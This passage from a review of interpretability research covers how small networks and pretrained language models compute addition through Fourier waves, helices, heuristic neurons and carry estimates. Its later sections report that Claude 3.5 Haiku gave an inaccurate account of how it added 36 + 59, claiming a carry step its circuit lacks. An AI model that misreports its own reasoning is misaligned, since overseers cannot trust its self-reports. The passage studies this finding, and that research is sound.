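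A good fit is weak evidence for one formula over the other. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) showed this with artificial logits in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. The Clock formula explained 81 per cent of the variance in pure Pizza logits, and vice versa.

### A more general description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. You can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one number in that range that fits both results.

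A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use a looser version, in which a neuron is active only when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Each group contains many candidates, so the network combines groups from several frequencies to single out the right answer. They prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a comfortable lead over the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this pattern closely. With a modulus of 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use frequencies for which the groups are exact remainder classes.

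The paper calls this an abstract algorithm, a template that leaves the details open, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. Both the Clock and the Pizza fit the template, so fitting it does not show which one a network uses. Nguyen (2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as distinct solutions and the approximate remainder theorem as the framework that unites them.

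### A correction to the Clock

A further paper from largely the same group disputes that the two are distinct. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at what the MLP's neurons receive, before any negative values are set to zero. In all the architectures they studied, this input is close to

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

which contains no product of the two numbers. If φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently across neurons, the neurons at one frequency together preserve four quantities: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These give the separate positions of a and b on their circles, and two independent circular positions form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. If φ₁ equals φ₂ in every neuron, only the sums cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb) are left. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they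 fill a disc. Simply adding matching coordinates turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two example networks. Both, including the supposed Clock, contained the disc. At the frequency examined in each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs. Across hundreds of training runs, networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention had similar phases, and φ₁ was mostly close to φ₂. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side learned the full torus.

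This corrects the claim that attention adds the angles before the MLP begins. It affects Nanda and colleagues' original account less, because they had already found that the MLP does part of the multiplication.

The paper's stronger conclusion, that the two kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm, goes somewhat beyond its evidence. In the networks with ordinary attention, attention also gives some neurons a product term. The paper recalculated gradient symmetricity for every combination of inputs and outputs and found that this measure does not always separate the two kinds of network, but by the paper's own classification the difference between the two groups was still very strong. The mechanisms do differ, though the difference looks more like one of degree than a choice between two separate circuits.

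Other evidence suggests that attention may not be the most important factor. On Zhong and colleagues' explanation, networks without attention should tend to learn the Pizza, but the ones Sager and colleagues trained had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, well into the Clock's range. These networks receive the two numbers through separate weights, whereas fixed attention adds the embeddings together before the MLP processes them. Both results seem to depend on whether the architecture forces this early addition.

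### What the algorithm leaves open

Even an accurate algorithm leaves out some facts about the network that carries it out. Sager and colleagues changed how strongly training adjusted each neuron and found the same wave-based computation spread over effectively 154 of the 256 neurons in some networks and 254 in others.

Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) re-examined Nanda and colleagues' original network in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*. Adding angles is equivalent to multiplying complex numbers. If one complex number is fixed and the other moves around a tiny circle, their exact product also traces a circle. Fuentes and colleagues measured what the network's MLP does to such circles at each key frequency. It turned them into ellipses, typically about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as wide. It also reversed their orientation, as a mirror would,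 at between 1 and 21 per cent of the sampled points, depending on the frequency.

Fuentes and colleagues consider their result consistent with the recovered algorithm, in which the network adds angles. The measurement required moving the inputs continuously, but the network only ever receives 113 separate numbers, and it adds every pair of them correctly. The trigonometric identities describe how the network combines these numbers, and they do not imply that its MLP would multiply correctly at every value in between.

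### When several explanations pass the same tests

The disputes so far concern particular accounts of individual networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether the standard tests could single out one explanation at all. They used networks small enough to try every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

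The researchers ran every possible part of the network with everything else removed, and found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate that matched its activations. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping in activations from another input. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

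The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

It is especially hard to find a unique interpretation of an XOR network, because XOR has only four input combinations and an interpretation only has to sort each neuron's activations into zeros and ones. The wave account of modular addition has to fit thousands of inputs and predict numerical details, such as two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, so far fewer alternatives could meet the same tests. But the dispute over the Clock and Pizza shows that some alternatives can. Méloux and colleagues also argue that anyone who expects larger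 models to have unique interpretations needs to show why they would.

In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They discuss stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and justify everything it omits. They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation and accepting any that lets researchers predict and control the network. Physics has a precedent, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

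### Grading explanations with proofs

Even if several explanations pass, some may be better than others. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes grading an explanation by using it to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the network. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing which cases don't need separate checks. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst case, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. A good explanation therefore gives a short proof that guarantees high accuracy.

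Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks find the largest number by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Some of the proofs used more of this explanation than others.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
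| Check the network's three pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation in more detail | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without exploiting the fact that some quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that the explanation fit more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for any mechanistic explanation because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

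This only partly answers Méloux and colleagues. Two incompatible explanations might yield equally good proofs, and a proof guarantees the network's performance, not that it uses a particular algorithm. But the method provides a common scale, and a plausible explanation that doesn't match the weights will score badly on it.

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their explanation that the MLP performs numerical integration. It let them prove an upper limit on the MLP's error without running it on every pair of inputs, which they could not have done knowing only that the MLP doubles angles. The proved limits were 48 to 70 per cent, but the actual errors were 3 to 5 per cent. They attribute the gap to incomplete understanding, since errors from neighbouring rectangles in the integration partly cancel and they had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

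Gross and colleagues met a similar obstacle. Simplifying several of a network's matrices separately introduced only a small error each time, and the actual combined error was also small. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. A poor grade can therefore mean that an explanation is wrong, or that it is right but the network also contains noise that nobody knows how to summarise.

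## How pretrained language models add numbers

The networks discussed so far learned only modular arithmetic. A pretrained language model learns addition while learning to predict the next token of ordinary text. Its sums don't wrap around at a modulus, and it has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Researchers therefore mostly study sums in which the numbers being added and the answer are each a single token. In Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 999 is one token, so the model produces an answer such as 130 in one step instead of digit by digit.

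### Rough size and remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. They trained it further on addition questions with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74 per cent of unseen questions right. They then converted each layer's output directly into logits for the possible answers.

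Between layers 20 and 30, the model's top prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93 = 108, for example, one MLP layer raised the scores of all even numbers.

Both kinds of contribution are waves across the possible answers. A low-frequency wave, which rises and falls once over several hundred numbers, can only indicate rough size. A high-frequency wave indicates a remainder. For example, a wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with period 10 peaks at every number with the same last digit. The strongest high-frequency waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The sum of the waves combines rough size with remainders, much like Claude 3.5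 Haiku's method for 36 + 59.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering the low or high frequencies out of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. Without filtering, the model's accuracy was 99.7 per cent.

| Frequencies removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also differed as the account predicts. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without high frequencies in attention, they were off by less than 6. So the MLPs mainly estimate the answer's size and attention mainly supplies the remainders, although the last column of the table suggests that the MLPs help with remainders too.

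The waves come from pretraining. A smaller version of GPT-2, trained on addition from random weights, reached only 54 per cent accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100 per cent in all five training runs. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from three other families, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4, and found that their number embeddings were very similar, with the same 63 strongest frequencies in every model.

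However, waves in the embeddings do not prove that a model can use them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, but a probe (a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations) did no better than chance at recovering a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. A wave at period 10 guarantees only that the average embedding differs between last digits. The embeddings of individual numbers can vary so much around those averages that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues direct this criticism at Zhou and colleagues and at Nanda and colleagues, but both studies also tested the waves with ablations.

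### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, worked with models that had no extra training in arithmetic. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. They proposed that each model represents a number a by nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

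A fitted matrix converts these nine quantities into a vector in the residual stream. With a single period, the numbers would lie along a helix that makes one turn every T numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the equivalent shape with four periods a generalised helix.

To add two numbers on such a helix, the model would need to add their angles on each circle and their positions along the line. For 27 + 48, this gives the following values.

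| | 27 | 48 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 27 | 48 | 75 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° |

The period-10 angle gives a last digit of 5, the period-100 angle gives 75 or 175, and the position on the line determines which. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line in GPT-J that fits the numbers almost perfectly, but adding positions along this line alone gave the right answer for under 20 per cent of sums below 100, compared with over 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. A small error on the line can turn 75 into 74 or 76, whereas neighbouring numbers are far apart on the circles for periods 2, 5 and 10.

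They tested the helix by patching, which means copying activations from one prompt into another. They recorded the activations at the first number of one sum and inserted them while the model processed a second sum with a different first number. At the most effective layer in GPT-J, this raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. Inserting only the four circles, without the line, raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any data.

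Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J combine the two helices. They suspect that these layers use the same trigonometric identities as the modular addition network, and they call the method the Clock because the helix of the sum appears at the end. This is rather weak evidence for the Clock, because the Pizza also ends with waves at the summed angle. The study shows how GPT-J represents the inputs and the answer much more clearly than how it computes the answer from the inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix of the sum had a smaller effect than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a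 modified algorithm.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do not use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, without training them further.

They first used patching to find the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for arithmetic, then replaced the activity of every other component with its average over many arithmetic prompts. They scored the remaining circuit by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit, scaled so that 0 is the model with every component replaced and 1 is the intact model. The circuit in Llama 3 8B scored 0.96. In the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep the score high.

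Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number or the result has a certain remainder, when the digits fit a pattern, or when the two inputs are equal. The neurons whose rules fit the problem each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if its most activating prompts overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers.

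They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. Other rules still supported the right answer, which would explain why accuracy didn't fall further. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the particular problem reduced accuracy almost to zero.

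More neurons had rules that covered the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than the problems it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly weaker when the model got the problem wrong. Some neurons failed to respond to problems that their rule covers, and others raised the right answer's logit too little. The researchers had expected the models to fail on problems that too few rules cover.

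### Whether the accounts conflict

A rule about remainders describes the same behaviour as a high-frequency wave, and a rule about ranges resembles a piece of a low-frequency one, although Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. Each neuron in the modular addition networks is active for a repeating set of inputs, so it would also look like a heuristic if examined alone. The neurons produce the cosine used to score the answers only in combination.

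*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests reconciling these accounts by treating heuristic neurons as parts of circuits that each handle one digit position. For example, one neuron is active for results from 900 to 999, which looks like a range rule but can also be described as detecting a 9 in the hundreds place. The evidence is a small qualitative study of individual neurons, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the sum's last digit, its tens digit and its remainders.

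The most direct evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that are important for addition, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes its output along the directions that represent waves of the same period. You can picture each neuron's contribution as an arrow on a circle, with a length that depends on how active the neuron is. Within a group, the arrows add up to one that points at the angle of the correct sum.

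Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones, and switching off just those two shifted probability from the right answer to the numbers just above and below it.

For these neurons at least, the two accounts seem to describe the same mechanism at different levels, but they differ on how general that mechanism is. A collection of separately learned rules may have gaps in unpredictable places, whereas evenly spaced waves would cover every number in the range. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) favours the view that the mechanism is general, because the parallel calculations are ambiguous individually but point to a single answer together. The imperfect responses that Nikankin and colleagues found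 are evidence against this view.

Models appear to use this mechanism however the problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and found a set of neurons that was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. The copied activity probably already contained the answer, so the result shows that the formats share a late stage of processing, but not how the model calculates the answer.

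### Months, weekdays and hours

Llama 3.1 8B can also answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" For intervals of up to one full cycle, Feucht and colleagues measured an accuracy of 82 per cent for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours on a 24-hour clock. The model's activations for month names lie on a circle in calendar order. Given the work on modular addition, a natural guess is that the model moves six steps round this circle.

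To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. A different method would give the same answer.

Feucht and colleagues established this by patching activations between questions about months and ordinary sums. They first looked for a small set of directions in the activations that hold the answer, and found that the answer appears at layer 18, at the last token. They then copied the activations along those directions from 6 + 8 into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". At the best layer, this worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

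In the other direction, they copied activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. It gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never answered with a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month. A circular representation of the answer month appears only in layers 22 to 25.

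The steering experiment used probes that the researchers had trained only on ordinary sums. For each period, the probes read the cosine and sine of the sum's angle. To change the answer to "four months after March" from July (3 + 4 = 7) to June (6), the researchers calculated the angle that 6 would have at each period and altered the activations to match. Edits like this shifted the model's answers towards the intended ones for months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had to make the new waves ten times as strong as the original ones, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

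The waves have periods of 2, 5, 10 and larger related numbers, as in decimal addition, rather than 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. The model is poor at explicit sums modulo 7, 12 and 24, even though its answers about weekdays, months and hours look like modular arithmetic. Some of its mistakes must arise when it converts the sum into an answer, because patching still recovered the correct sum for 63 per cent of the questions about months that it got wrong. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the conversion works.

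Models sometimes compare quantities using rough cues instead of first converting them into a common form. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The models' preferences fit a combination of two cues, one favouring the larger numeral and the other the larger unit, better than they fit exact conversion. For metric lengths that were nearly equal, the exact difference explained 2 per cent of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, while the signs of the two cues explained 76 per cent.

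### Carry errors

Some models read and write each digit as a separate token. They write a sum from left to right, so they have to know whether a column receives a carry before they have written any of the digits to its right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a column's carry potential as

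Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the language model estimates Φ as a continuous quantity, with some random noise, and rounds the estimate down. If so, errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number, because a little noise can change the carry, and rare when Φ is near 1.5. The measured error rates follow this pattern. With noise of about 0.05, this rounding hypothesis explains 80 per cent of the variation in how often the digits are wrong by one.

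An intervention supports the account. When the researchers pushed the final-layer activations along the direction from states with a carry of 1 to states with a carry of 2, the digit changed from 4 to 5. A push of about 0.3 was enough when the model had wrongly written 4, compared with about 0.5 when 4 was correct.

The activations also contain information that could correct some of the errors. Using separate probes for the column's own total and the carry potential raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. When Wen and colleagues supplied the true carry and used only the probe for the column total, the share rose to 96.0 per cent. When they supplied the true column total and used the probe for the carry, it reached only 90.5 per cent. The carry seems to be the main source of error. But they relied largely on probes and low-dimensional maps of the activations, and did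 not identify the circuit that estimates Φ.

Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They looked for close carry errors, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These are the columns where Φ is just below or just above 1. They also looked for misalignment errors, in which the model seems to add the numbers as if one were shifted a few places to one side. Together, the two types account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

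Close carry errors mostly behave as if they were independent. If each close carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n close carries should be correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the results largely fit this formula. Misalignment seems to depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and is more accurate when the number of digits is a multiple of three.

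GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were too low by exactly 10 in 46 per cent of cases, which looks like a missed carry but may have another cause. Missed carries would make these errors more common when the units digits add up to at least 10, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They trace the errors to the final stage, where, if the correct answer is 75, the wave with period 10 also raises the scores of 65 and 85.

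The account of carry errors also does not extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, the noisy rounding model predicted its error rates less accurately than assuming the same rate everywhere. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7 per cent of the time. Chance would give about 44 per cent, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one.

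Whether a digit is odd or even and its remainder when divided by 5 together determine the digit, so the pattern would make sense if the model kept the wave with period 2 but lost the one with period 5. This is only a hypothesis, since Bolton and colleagues examined the models' answers and did not intervene on their activations. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested, which were also much less accurate.

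A transformer can learn to carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the model represents the carry into the next digit. The paper suggests that large pretrained models lack such a systematic procedure because their training data never forced them to learn one.

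### How the evidence differs from the small networks

Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside the proposed circuit in the modular addition network, and the network performed slightly better. No study of a pretrained model has come close to isolating a circuit this completely. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the most important 1 per cent of neurons and held the others at their average, and the model still solved 80 per cent of the prompts they used. When they also replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model retained about three quarters of that performance. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified are all in one layer. Keeping only those neurons reduced accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods.

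The results are also averages over selected prompts. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. identified their circuits using only problems that the models had answered correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same for their patching. This reduces noise, but the recovered mechanism describes only how the models reach correct answers. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and the mechanism leaves those out.

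A formula for how a model adds may hold only for the kinds of input it was tested on. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so the helix covers only the numbers from 0 to 99. A formula for how GPT-J adds 27 and 48 therefore may not describe how it adds 120 and 150. The formula also cannot be the whole procedure in a model such as Gemma 2, which reads each digit as a separate token and must assemble the numbers before adding them. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on arithmetic prompts worked poorly on numbers in ordinary text, although probes trained on ordinary text worked on both.

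## What a language model says about how it added

Unlike the modular addition networks, Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer questions. Lindsey and colleagues recovered the method it used for 36 + 59 and also asked it how it got the answer, so its account can be checked against the circuit.

### The circuit for 36 + 59

The researchers used a tracing method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a replacement model, which imitates the original but has features in place of MLP neurons. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features affected each other and the output on one prompt. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing features in that model and observing what changed.

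To find out what each feature responds to, researchers gave the model all 10,000 addition problems that use two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid. A feature that responds to totals of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to particular last digits appears as a regular pattern of points.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. In the first, features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for the last digits lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Both paths lead to features for sums ending in 95. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third path of intermediate precision.

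The features in the middle of each path work like entries in an addition table. The model needs some such step because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and is active if the total is positive. For any feature, therefore,

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both totals on the left to be positive. At least one total on the right would then be positive, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

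Interventions mostly confirmed the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the answer changed to 98, while the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. The new last digit matches that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for 9 changed the answer to 91, even though 6 + 6 ends in 2, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

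A cleaner result came from a text that doesn't mention addition. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts 1995 as the year. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active because the volume number ends in 6 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding, ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

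### The model's account

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it described the school method. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same set of features as for the bare sum, so it had not switched methods.

| The model's account | The recovered circuit |
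|---|---|
| It added the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 | A feature combines the 6 and the 9, but leads only to "ends in 5" |
| It carried the 1 | Nothing corresponds to a carry |
| It added the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | No step adds the tens digits; the 9 comes from the estimate of the sum's size |
| The result was 95 | The result was 95 |

The model's account is partly right about the ones digit, since the model seems to have memorised the one-digit addition table. The account is wrong about the rest, and it describes the steps as sequential, although the two paths run in parallel.

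The interventions support this reading, though the answer 98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the school method would also give 98 if the 6 became a 9 (39 + 59 = 98). The features for the estimate hardly changed, which fits the school method less well, because in that method the tens digit can't be computed until the carry from the ones is known.

The same account might be closer to the truth for the open-weight models in which *Modular Arithmetic* found a separate circuit for each digit position. But its example, 347 + 231, needs no carry, and carries have been hard to find inside models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for an internal "carry the one" variable by swapping activations between sums with and without a carry. The swap seemed to work in the middle layers, but in those examples the carry always varied with the tens digit of the answer, so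 the swap had probably moved that digit instead. The swap failed completely on examples that separated the two. The best evidence for an internal carry is the steering experiment in Qwen3-4B, where Wen and colleagues changed a digit by pushing the activations from one carry state towards another.

### Why the account was wrong

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they traced only the answer 95 and not the words of the explanation. If they are right, changing how the model adds should not change its explanation, and nobody appears to have tried this. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) offers some indirect support. Blandfort asked language models how they would behave in situations such as being pressed to change an answer. Even when the models saw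 the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Blandfort did not study arithmetic, but models' descriptions of their own behaviour, at least, seem to come from a general picture of AI systems.

The model may also have taken the question as a request to justify its answer. "How did you get that?" often is such a request, and the school method is a good justification of 95. Someone who worked out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1 might still explain the answer to a child by adding in columns. People also give inaccurate histories without noticing. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people gave plausible reasons for preferring one item, but those reasons did not reflect how they had chosen it.

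This would explain why the model described the school method, but "I carried the 1" is still a false statement about what it did. It also leaves open whether the model could have described its steps accurately if the question had clearly asked for them, since Lindsey and colleagues report only one wording of the question.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) speculates that language models turn parallel computation into a sequential story. That may have happened here, but putting the computation into words doesn't require it, since two sentences are enough to describe both paths.

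The model's account could also be less wrong than it seems, because the graph is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also take attention patterns as given. The model could compute a carry in a part that the graph misses. Finding one would show that the account is more accurate than it seems, but not that the model used the carry to write the account.

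The evidence for the circuit is much stronger than the evidence about the model's explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in a smaller, 18-layer model, and it broadly matches the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues found in open-weight models. The explanation comes from a single published exchange. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, relies on the same exchange when it says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies. No other group seems to have published a replication in which they recovered a model's addition circuit and then asked the same model how it added.

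### Hearsay

A replication would be harder to interpret now. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku five months before it published the circuit, so the model could not have learned about the circuit from the paper, but later models could have. A later model's explanation that it estimates the size of the sum and separately looks up the last digit may be accurate and still only repeat what researchers wrote about an earlier model.

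*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* distinguishes between whether a self-report is accurate, meaning true, and whether it is grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes. If a report is grounded, a different state would have led to a different report. A model may accurately call itself a transformer because it was trained to, without having examined its own architecture.

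In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) makes a similar point using the philosophy of testimony. A witness's statement is evidence about the weather only if the weather is one of the reasons she made it. Šekrst traced small language models' statements about being conscious back to their training data. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge pretraining text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers chose for later training. The denials are therefore good evidence of what the developers chose, but no evidence about whether the models are conscious. The same search could show whether a model's training data described parallel addition, if its developer publishes that data.

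Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must not be solvable from the input alone. Asking a recent model how it adds 36 and 59 fails this condition, because anyone who has read the published description of the method can give the expected answer without access to the model's activations. A better test would use a model whose method differs from the published one, or alter the model's method and check whether its description changes accordingly.

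### When written steps cause the answer

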